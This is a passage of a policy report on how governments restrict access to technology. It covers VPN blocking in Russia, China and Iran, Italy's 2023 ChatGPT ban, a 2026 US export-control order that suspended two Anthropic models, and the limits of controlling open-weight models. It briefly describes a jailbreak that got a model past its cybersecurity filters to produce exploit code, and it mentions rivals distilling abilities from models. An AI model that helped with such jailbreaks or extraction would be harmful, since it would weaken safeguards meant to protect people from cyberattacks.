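Roskomnadzor's new filtering system, which uses machine learning and cost 2.27 billion rubles (about $28 million), was completed around the same time. It is a plausible cause of the faster blocking, but there is no direct evidence for this.

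Heavier filtering has also made the informal market riskier. Complaints of suspected fraud in server deals rose from 131 in August to 379 in October, most often about sellers who took the money and provided nothing. Buyers have few ways to get their money back, much like people who buy cryptocurrency informally in China.

It is still unclear whether the autumn blocks have reduced VPN use. Levada's 36% dates from March, and the available reports suggest that people responded to earlier blocks by keeping more VPNs, sometimes sharing access with relatives (Antipov, *VPN как коммунальный платёж*, 2026). Use of blocked messaging apps seems to have recovered slightly. In October Digital Budget found that WhatsApp's audience on Android phones was growing for the first time since the blocks, and that Telegram's was growing too, according to CNews' *Впервые с начала блокировок число российских пользователей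 WhatsApp рвануло вверх* (2026). Re: Russia had also noted a sharp initial fall after earlier blocks, followed by stability or renewed growth. But the October figures came before the November blocks, which may be harder to get around. So far the evidence supports a lasting reduction in how often people use Telegram, but not a fall in the number of people with VPNs.

The government has budgeted a record 60 billion rubles (roughly $750 million) for traffic filtering over the next three years. In October the ministry was also considering a cap on how much foreign data each person can use, on home connections as well as phones. Roskomnadzor's equipment would enforce it. Meduza's *Russia still hasn’t found an effective way to curb VPNs* explains that the plan would probably identify foreign traffic by its address. The equipment would then no longer need to recognise a well-disguised VPN, because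 the user would run out of data anyway. But ordinary web pages also load images, fonts and videos from abroad, so the cap could affect people who have never used a VPN.

Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Russian digital rights group Internet Protection Society, told The Moscow Times that the state could fully block VPNs only by limiting the whole country to approved sites. The authorities already impose this limit during local mobile shutdowns. Doing so nationwide would cut Russian companies off from foreign customers and suppliers, including those the government depends on to sell oil and buy drone parts.

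## VPN restrictions in China and Iran

Russia cracked down on VPNs after tens of millions of people had come to depend on foreign apps. China began blocking foreign websites much earlier, and its blocks keep most people out, though determined users can get past them. That may be enough for a government that wants to shape what the general public reads and can tolerate a small, well-informed minority. Iran's government has similar aims, but most Iranian internet users appear to have a VPN.

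### China's licensing rule

The Great Firewall is the filtering system that blocks many foreign sites in mainland China, including Google, YouTube, Facebook and X. A 1996 regulation requires anyone who connects to a foreign network to go through a state-licensed telecoms company. China does not ban VPNs outright, but providing one without approval is illegal. Businesses can use approved VPNs, but *Behind the Great Firewall* (Batke and Edelson, 2026) explains that the authorities can see which sites people visit through them.

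Chinese authorities have mostly punished sellers. In 2017 a court in Guangxi sentenced Wu Xiangyang to five and a half years in prison for selling VPN services without a licence, and Apple removed unlicensed VPN apps from its Chinese store. Ordinary users have occasionally paid small fines. In December 2018 police in Guangdong province fined a man 1,000 yuan (about $145) for using a circumvention app. Global Voices' *Chinese authorities go after citizens for using VPNs, skirting online censorship* (2019) reports that the police cited the 1996 regulation because they could not justify the fine under the new cybersecurity law. Police in Hubei province later fined two men 200 and 500 yuan. Parete's *No Scaling the Wall in Hubei* describes the Hubei fines as a possible shift, because the police had largely tolerated personal use that did not challenge the state.

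A draft cybercrime law that China's police ministry published in January 2026 would go further by forbidding people to illegally make, sell, provide or use tools that can evade state supervision (Nie, 2026, *New PRC Cybercrime Law Heralds Digital Iron Curtain*). People who provide such tools could face fines of up to 500,000 yuan (about $72,500) even if they earned nothing, and police could detain offenders for up to 15 days without a trial. Nie warns that the draft has no explicit exemption for company VPNs, although the word "illegally" may leave room for approved ones. Nie expected the legislature to pass the law by late 2027.

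### Friction and the number of users

Margaret Roberts, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that the Firewall works mainly through friction. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Roberts, 2017), she compares censorship to a tax. A person who wants a blocked page has to find a VPN, often pay for it, and put up with a slower connection. People who value foreign information highly will do this, and most others will read something easier to reach.

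Surveys that Roberts cites found that only about 3% to 5% of urban residents used a VPN. These users were younger, richer, better educated and more interested in politics than other residents. Many people who knew about VPNs but did not use one told researchers that they had no reason to, did not know how, or found it too much trouble, and very few mentioned fear. Only about half of internet users knew that the Firewall existed, so many people may mistake a blocked page for a technical fault.

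The number of VPN users in China is uncertain. Parete mentions estimates of up to 90 million, which would be about 8% of the country's roughly 1.1 billion internet users. A market research firm published the same figure in 2014, so it may be out of date.

Batke and Edelson used a newer source, leaked reports from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that monitored internet traffic in the Xinjiang region. From January to July 2023, traffic to and from foreign countries averaged just over 4% of all the traffic that crossed the region's borders. They conclude that VPN users probably make up a few percent of China's population, far below the highest earlier estimate of 30%. Many attempts to open blocked sites seem to have failed. About 48,000 users a day connected to Google but exchanged an average of only 1.7 megabytes each, less than a single search requires.

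Xinjiang is an extreme case, because the state has severely punished people there merely for having WhatsApp on their phones. Batke and Edelson argue that use elsewhere could be two or three times as high and still be below 10%. A more serious difficulty is that the share of traffic may differ from the share of users. If VPN users sent only a tenth of their data abroad and used the rest on Chinese video apps, 4% of traffic could come from 40% of users. The low estimate is more convincing because surveys of VPN use gave similar results.

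### What students did with free access

In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2018), Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested whether friction alone keeps people from blocked sites. Between 2015 and 2017, they recruited 1,807 students at two Beijing universities and set aside 331 who already used a circumvention tool. They offered a random two-thirds of the remaining 1,476 a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools on the market, which took less than a minute to set up.

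Only 55% of the students who received just the free subscription activated it. By comparison, 86% of students who won a free account with a Chinese video service at the same time activated that account within a week. About a quarter of the students who activated the tool did not become regular users, which leaves roughly 40% of the group as active users. These users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, mostly on services such as Google and YouTube, and fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news. So at most about 2% of the students who got free access became regular readers of the news the government was trying to keep out.

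Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read the Chinese edition of the New York Times. For two months they sent newsletters describing foreign news sites, with no visible effect. Over the next two months they gave four quizzes that students could answer from the paper's front page, and offered $2.50 for each correct answer. Students who had both the tool and the encouragement began to read the paper, and they continued for more than a year after the payments stopped. At the end of the study, 23% of them paid to renew their subscription to the tool.

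They also became better informed about censored events, less trusting of the government and more pessimistic about the economy than students who had received neither the tool nor the encouragement. However, much of their knowledge did not spread. When one student learned about a censored event, a roommate was only about 13 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that, at this rate, the government could give many more students uncensored access without the information reaching most of the others.

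The experiment supports part of Roberts's argument but shows that inconvenience cannot be the only obstacle. Most students did not want foreign news even when it was free, probably because they did not know what they were missing and had plenty of Chinese alternatives. Fear is a less likely explanation, even though the students knew that the tool logged their browsing, because $2.50 would be unlikely to persuade a frightened student and most of the participants who used the tool visited pornography sites with it. The results are harder to apply to older or less educated people, or to China today, where police have become more willing to punish users.

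### The block on Instagram

The Firewall works less well when the government suddenly blocks something that people already use. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, collected public posts tagged with a location in mainland China. The average number of people posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, about 53% of the earlier level. Those still posting after the block must have been using a VPN or something similar.

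Many Instagram users in China got a VPN only after the government blocked the app. One VPN app, VPN Express, rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth among iPhone downloads in China. Hobbs and Roberts estimate that between 8 and 16 million people got past the Great Firewall to keep using Instagram. The estimate is rough because it depends on guesses about how many users post and how many tag their location, and the Instagram data end a month after the block.

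As in Russia, people could use the same VPN to open other blocked services. The number of new Twitter accounts in China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block, although China had blocked Twitter since 2009. The new users were less political than existing users, and nearly 80% of the first accounts they followed belonged to entertainers or athletes. Within about a day, though, they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as existing users. Views of banned Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also jumped, including pages on the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, which people used to evading censorship had probably read long before. The Hong Kong protests alone probably don't explain the rise in Twitter use, because they had begun three days earlier and Twitter use in Hong Kong did not rise in the same way.

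Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. It differs from the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something makes more people want to see it. The block did reduce access to Instagram, which lost about half its active users in China, but it also left millions of people who had never cared about politics with a way to read anything. Some of the effect lasted. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, about three times as many people discussed his death from the group that had joined Twitter in the week of the block as from the group that had joined in an average week before it. But the first group was about six times as large, so each member was only about half as likely to become interested in such topics.

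They expect the effect to be strong when a block is sudden, when people have no good substitute, and when they are unlikely to be punished for evasion. China's block of Google was not sudden, since the government slowed its services for years before blocking them completely in 2014. A crisis can also make people willing to go to the trouble of evading censorship. Roberts cites survey evidence that many more people used VPNs in the days after a deadly explosion in the port of Tianjin in 2015, and *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) reports an increase during the pandemic.

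The government can respond by making VPNs harder to use. VPN firms reported disruptions starting in late 2014, a few weeks after the Instagram block, although Hobbs and Roberts could not establish that the block caused them. HRIC (2026), a human rights group, reported that several circumvention services were closing because they could no longer operate reliably.

### Iran blocks the apps people use

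On 30 April 2018, a prosecutor's office in Tehran ordered internet providers to block Telegram, which had about 40 million users in Iran, roughly half the population. Iranians had used it to organise protests the previous winter, and to read news, run shops and talk to their families. President Hassan Rouhani publicly criticised the order.

After banning Telegram, Iran's government promoted domestic messaging apps, but many people suspected that the state could read their messages. Some people kept using Telegram through a VPN or through two modified versions, Hotgram and Telegram Talaei, which worked without one. Critics believed that the state was behind these versions, and Google began removing them from phones in 2019 because it considered them unsafe. In a 2021 poll by the Iranian Students Polling Agency, more than a third of adults still used Telegram. The ban had probably driven many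 users away from the app, but WhatsApp, which was still legal, had become more popular, so another foreign company had gained much of the lost activity.

In September 2022, protests spread across Iran after Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman, died in the custody of the morality police. Within days the authorities blocked WhatsApp and Instagram, the last big foreign social networks that most Iranians could open freely. Many small businesses lost their main way of reaching customers, and people who had managed without Telegram now had a much stronger reason to install a VPN.

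Surveys since then have estimated that around 80% or more of Iran's internet users use VPNs. These include surveys by the Tehran E-Commerce Association, a trade body that opposes the blocks. Online surveys probably overrepresent heavy internet users, so the true share may be lower. But even 40% would be several times the likely share in China.

In February 2024 the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, Iran's highest body for internet policy, published a rule that forbade people to use VPNs without a permit. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had approved it. The rule set no specific penalty for users, and officials could hardly prosecute them all, since most of the country's internet users used VPNs. That December, under a new president who had promised to ease restrictions, the council voted to unblock WhatsApp and the Google Play app store. Telegram, Instagram, YouTube and X remained blocked.

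### The market in access

International sanctions prevent most Iranians from paying a foreign VPN firm by card. Some use free tools such as Psiphon, which the US government has helped to fund, and many buy access from local resellers by bank transfer. Iranian members of parliament and newspapers have accused people close to the authorities of running or protecting this trade. The accusers have seldom named sellers or published evidence that outsiders can check. Their suspicion has some support, because the state supervises the banks and could use payments to trace at least the larger sellers. But such payments can be hard to tell from ordinary transfers, as Nigeria's banks found.

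There is evidence that the Iranian authorities give some people unfiltered access. In November 2025 X began to display the country from which each account connects. The accounts of several Iranian officials and pro-government journalists appeared to connect directly from Iran, although X is blocked there and a VPN would normally have shown another country. People who defend the blocks can avoid them by using these privileged lines, which Iranians call "white SIM cards".

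### Shutting down the whole connection

A government can disable nearly all VPNs by cutting the country's international links. Iran cut them for several days in June 2025, during its war with Israel, and said it was protecting the country against cyberattacks. It cut them again on 8 January 2026, during nationwide protests, and only began to restore access after about three weeks. When the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, Iran imposed another shutdown that lasted many weeks.

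Iran has built a national network on which domestic banks and apps can keep working while foreign sites are unreachable. Some people got around the shutdowns with smuggled Starlink satellite internet terminals, although Iran had made using them a crime in 2025. A terminal costs far more than a VPN, and the authorities also tried to jam the signal, so only a small minority could use one. Shutdowns therefore keep far more people from reaching foreign sites than any VPN rule does, but they also cut off exporters, programmers and everyone else who works with foreign customers.

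### Early blocks and late blocks

China and Iran differ mainly in when they blocked foreign services. China blocked Facebook, Twitter and YouTube by 2009, before most of its people were online, and Chinese companies then built WeChat, Weibo and Douyin without those competitors. People who first went online after the blocks had no Facebook contacts to lose. Batke and Edelson found that in Xinjiang the five most popular domestic apps had 25 times as many users as the five most popular foreign apps they could track, and carried about 1,000 times as much data.

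Iran blocked Telegram, WhatsApp and Instagram after people had already built their social lives and businesses on them, and it had no substitute that the public trusted. China's Instagram block helps separate the effect of blocking an app people already rely on from other differences between the countries. The same government used the same Firewall as in its earlier blocks, but about half of Instagram's active users stayed because they already relied on it.

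Timing is unlikely to fully explain the difference between China and Iran. China has far more money and skilled engineers for filtering, and its domestic market is large enough to support good apps. Iran might have lacked such apps even if it had blocked foreign services ten years earlier. Late blocks can also partly succeed, as Russia's 2026 campaign against Telegram did, but that took heavy filtering and a domestic app installed on every new phone.

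## Orders that switched off hosted AI models: Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026

The developer of a hosted AI model can block users itself, so a government can enforce a ban by ordering the developer to do so. China and Iran filter their own networks because most foreign services will not block Chinese or Iranian users for them. In 2023 OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT within about a day of an order from Italy's data protection authority. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most capable models worldwide on the evening it received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Each order ended within a month.

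### Italy's order to OpenAI

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT, then less than four months old, exposed some users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Press reports of the fault led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

On 30 March the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, used an emergency procedure to order OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. Pollicino and De Gregorio (2023), in *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT*, list the grounds for the order. OpenAI told people too little about the data it collected, and the Garante saw no legal basis for its mass collection of personal data to train its models. OpenAI also did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13.

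The Associated Press (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that it was unclear how Italy would block ChatGPT nationwide. Italy did not have to, because OpenAI blocked access itself. ChatGPT cannot answer a question without processing what the user types, so blocking users in Italy was the only quick way to obey. Disobeying could have cost OpenAI up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. The company also told the Garante that it was willing to cooperate (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2023).

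On 12 April the authority set out what OpenAI had to do by 30 April to get the order lifted. The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) also required a system to keep out children under 13 and older minors who lacked their parents' consent, and a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the web to tell people how OpenAI used their data for training. ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. OpenAI had made its privacy policy easier to find and added a form that let people refuse the use of their data for training. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that the form was for people across the European Union, so Italy's order changed the service in other countries too.

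Pollicino and De Gregorio think a general ban was disproportionate. The Garante did not explain in its order how it had weighed people's freedom to use ChatGPT, and they argue that talking to OpenAI first could have produced the same safeguards without a ban. That is possible, but OpenAI had a much stronger reason to act quickly while it was losing its Italian users.

The Garante's emergency order brought changes within four weeks, but its later fine against OpenAI was unsuccessful. In November 2024, 19 months after the order, it fined the company €15 million over the same issues and for OpenAI's failure to report the March 2023 breach. The Court of Rome (2026) annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, having suspended it a year earlier, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026)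 reports that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under EU rules, a company with a base in one member state answers mainly to that state's regulator, and by then OpenAI's base was in Ireland.

### What happened to Italian programmers

Some Italians immediately looked for ways around the block. Pollicino and De Gregorio mention reports of a 400% increase in VPN downloads, but the figure has no baseline. Two economists at Monash University in Australia provide better evidence, although the two versions of their study reached very different conclusions.

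*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy with those in Austria and France before and after Italy's ban. The study covered more than 8,000 users and reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% for two business days and then recovered.

The 50% figure is the fall in the chance that a programmer published a release, a finished version of a program for others to download, on a given day. This is a narrower measure than output. The chance fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4%, and only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change in that group, and none of the four measures changed significantly among other users. Only one of the eight comparisons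 showed a significant effect, and with that many comparisons there is a fair chance of finding one by luck.

The second version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), formally replaced the first. It covered more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at the four working days before the ban and the four after it. It also made releases one part of a broader measure of output and split users by account age, treating those who had joined in 2017 or later as less experienced.

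The table gives the main results. The averages are low because most users do nothing on most days. The last column shows roughly how likely such a result would be by chance alone, corrected for the large number of comparisons. Researchers usually want this to be below 0.05.

| Group and measure | Average | Estimated effect of the ban | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users: any output that day | 23.1% | up 0.6 points | 0.960 |
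| All users: closing an issue (a reported bug or task) | 1.4% | down 0.45 points | 0.083 |
| Less experienced: any output that day | 23.4% | up 1.9 points | 0.179 |
| Less experienced: share of suggested changes that project owners accepted | 2.6% | up 1.2 points | below 0.001 |
| Experienced: closing an issue | 2.0% | down 0.8 points | 0.110 |

The evidence does not support the claim that the ban halved Italian developers' output. The losses among experienced users are uncertain. They closed about 39% fewer issues, but this result is not significant after the correction. In a separate comparison of people working on the same projects, experienced Italians closed fewer issues and produced slightly less than their European peers, which gives the result some support.

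The gain for less experienced users is the most robust finding. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that losing ChatGPT helped beginners because it had given them code with faults they could not recognise. But a rise of almost half in accepted changes within four days is surprisingly large for the removal of one tool. The same analysis of the pre-Easter week of 2022, when there was no ban, showed no similar pattern, which makes a holiday effect less likely.

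Both versions contain the same evidence on evasion. On 3 April, the first working day after the ban, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 percentage points higher than the researchers estimated they would have been without it. The effect faded over the next three days. Google scales its figures to the total number of searches, so they do not show how many people searched for VPNs or installed one.

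The researchers also found about 9% more Italians using bridges, unlisted entry points to the anonymity network Tor, and took this as a sign that people were trying to reach ChatGPT. This is weaker evidence because a bridge hides the use of Tor from the user's internet provider, and OpenAI, not Italian providers, was blocking access. OpenAI would see the address where traffic left Tor whether or not the user had entered through a bridge.

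All of these results cover one week and concern an early chatbot that often made mistakes in code. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The results are weak evidence of the effects of losing a model in 2026, when developers were handing whole tasks to AI.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had filters that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending their own systems.

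At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It required a licence before the company gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

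Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, although the letter did not forbid Americans to use them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It could estimate a customer's location from their internet address, as OpenAI had done for Italy, but a German engineer in San Francisco and an American colleague at the next desk have the same address. A rule based on location instead of nationality would have cut off only foreign countries.

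The government published no reasons for the order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI. Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order when it refused.

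The partner was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It warned that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, new releases would stop across the industry.

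Eighteen days later Anthropic said that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The company had since tested other models, including its own older and much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, and said they could all produce the same demonstration.

If those tests are right, the order did not keep any dangerous ability from foreign users, because they could get the same help elsewhere. The tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had a great deal to lose, but the government published no evidence against them and ended the controls within three weeks. Officials could still argue that they had to stop access before anyone knew how far the jailbreak went, and settle the technical questions later. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* finds this argument persuasive.

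In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the letter as further political punishment, while others thought Anthropic had provoked the letter by advertising how dangerous the underlying model was.

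Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. This suggests officials were worried about more than one company, although Anthropic had received an order after launch rather than a request before it.

### Whether access is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never on this scale.

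When someone abroad uses Fable 5, the model's weights stay on a server, usually in the United States, and only text goes back and forth. An exported chip, by contrast, leaves the country, and the encryption controls of the 1990s covered programs that foreigners would hold and run themselves.

The department's past opinions weaken its case. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code, was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been largely unnecessary if the department already had that power.

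The position of foreigners inside the United States depends on the "deemed export" rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The rule probably covers Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights. It is much harder to apply to customers, who never see the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the department said that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology.

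The government has two possible replies. One is that access would let a rival copy part of what the model can do through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. But the rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. It would be odd to treat a chat with a model more strictly.

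The other reply is that the model's answers are the controlled technology, because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thinks this could arguably justify controls on particular kinds of answer. To justify a ban on all access, though, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. The letter also named the two models rather than particular answers.

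The order's breadth was probably its greatest legal weakness. One of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military intelligence in specified countries, including China and Russia, but the order also covered Britons and Canadians.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers. According to Harvard Law Review, it also argued that the model and its answers count as informational materials, which another American law protects from some trade restrictions. The department withdrew the order a week later, while the case was still pending.

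### How access came back

Commerce first reopened access to Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. In a second letter on 26 June, it exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. This order makes sense if the main problem was knowing who the users were, since the government could approve a hundred named organisations but could not check Fable 5's customers one by one.

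The department ended the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days offline. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also made several promises. It would:

- give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both before release;
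- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research; and
- work with other companies on a shared standard for safety tests.

Some of this was a continuation of Anthropic's existing work with the government. The company presented all of it as its own commitments, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said only that the two sides had worked to make sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, so it is hard to tell what the government had demanded.

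Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Their proposal has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic, the June jailbreak would have scored very low on the first criterion. An agreed scale would have given both sides a way to argue about whether the danger justified the order, though it would not have settled whether access is an export.

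### Where the users went

Most people who lost Fable 5 had used it for only three days and could easily switch to another model. The Next Web reported that developers went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's earlier Opus models, which the order did not cover. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to move their software to another model. Much of the activity therefore shifted to other American hosted models, some of them also run by Anthropic.

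The order seems to have hurt Anthropic's business only briefly. Revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, but had recovered by August, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026), a press report copied to the Link mailing list. OpenAI was gaining ground by then, but the report links that to the launch of the cheaper GPT-5.6 in July.

Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) makes the best-known argument that the order helped open-weight rivals. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the letter and advertised it as available without borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own model a day later, and the Japanese company Sakana promoted a new model as free of the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe all three announcements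 as responses to American policy.

The advertising may have been a response to the order, but the models were very unlikely to be, since training one takes far longer than a day. According to an article posted at kapook.pages.dev, other open models appeared on or before the day of the order. The article also reports that Z.ai timed its release to 5:21 pm, which suggests that the company took advantage of the order.

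GLM-5.2 topped the rankings of open models within a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*. It might have done so anyway. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that it came within a percentage point of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one important test at about a fifth of the cost, and that businesses were already turning to Chinese models to save money.

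Figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, also show that the trend began earlier. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models grew from less than 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese companies made the four most-used models there in the week of the order, which came on the Friday evening. OpenRouter's customers choose among models by price and quality, so they probably switch more readily than ChatGPT or Claude subscribers.

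The order may have had a slower effect on trust. *The Batch*, a newsletter on AI, argued in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* that the order was speeding up efforts by companies and governments to secure AI that nobody else can switch off. This is plausible, because foreign banks and ministries had seen a service disappear in an evening for reasons unrelated to anything they had done. But such customers would take months or years to change suppliers, so usage figures from June 2026 cannot show whether they did.

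### Why the orders worked quickly, and what leaks

For each order to work, only one company had to start refusing requests. Users had no copy of the model to fall back on, unlike people who had downloaded PGP or a file-sharing program. Both companies also had strong reasons to obey. OpenAI wanted to keep its European customers, and Anthropic is an American company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

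The governments also acted so quickly that nobody outside them checked the orders first. Stanzione signed the Italian order before the authority's other board members took part, and Anthropic received a letter that gave no details of the danger.

When a company switches a model off for everyone, almost nothing can leak. Leakage begins when some people keep access, and it can take several routes:

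- Users can connect through a VPN server in a permitted country, which was the obvious way around OpenAI's block on Italy.
- Someone in a permitted country can open an account and let others use it, or sell access to it.
- Other companies build a model into their own products. Their customers may then use it without having an account with the developer, so each company in the chain would have to check its own users. Greenberg Traurig warned companies to look for such links in office software and automated tools.
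- An authorised user can simply pass on the answers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* notes that nothing in the American order stopped a US citizen from questioning the model and sending the results abroad.

A provider can make most of these routes harder by checking identity documents and payment cards, and by closing accounts that behave like resellers. It has an advantage over a government trying to filter VPNs, because it sees every request and can connect suspicious ones to an account. But these checks take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and they do little to stop legitimate users from passing answers on to others.

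How much leakage matters depends on the purpose of the order. If 5% of Italian users had kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, the Garante would still have protected most Italians from the practices it objected to. A foreign intelligence service needs only one working account to ask for help with a cyberattack, so the same 5% leakage could defeat an order meant to prevent such help. Distillation falls in between, because a rival developer needs a very large number of answers, which gives the provider more chances to notice. Even so, Anthropic has repeatedly said that foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, extracted abilities from its models in this way.

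## Restricting open-weight models that anyone can download

OpenAI could shut Italians out of ChatGPT, and Anthropic could switch off Fable 5, because every request ran on computers they controlled. The developer of an open-weight model loses that control once it publishes the model, because people can download it and run it on their own computers. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had banned the public from running a published model.

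A government can try to stop people from running a model that is already public, try to keep developers from publishing the next one, or forbid a particular use of any model. These aims need different kinds of rule, and people who argue about "banning open models" often have different aims in mind.

### Copies and altered versions

Many developers publish their weights on Hugging Face, an American website for sharing AI models. If a government banned a model, Hugging Face could delete the file in minutes, but not the copies people had already downloaded. Other sites would still offer the file, including ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba runs. People can also share weights over BitTorrent, as the French company Mistral did when it released its first model in 2023.

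In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but about a week later someone posted a BitTorrent link on a public message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model stayed easy to find. Within days, a programmer had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop.

People also change the models they download. They can train a model further on their own data, merge it with another model, or compress it by storing each parameter less precisely. These changes make a banned model hard to recognise. The simplest check is to compare a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with a list of banned models' hashes, but changing a single parameter gives a completely different hash.

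A model's name does not reliably show which model it was built on. Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model in June 2026 that was a version of Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security.

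### Who could keep running a banned model

The size of a model largely determines who can run it without help. Developers often publish weights at two bytes per parameter, and users can compress them to half a byte with a modest loss of quality. A model with 27 billion parameters then needs about 13.5 GB (27 billion × 0.5 bytes), which fits on a good laptop. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 GB. Holding the weights alone would take six GPUs (the chips that run most large models) with 96 GB of memory each. In practice it takes more, because the model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

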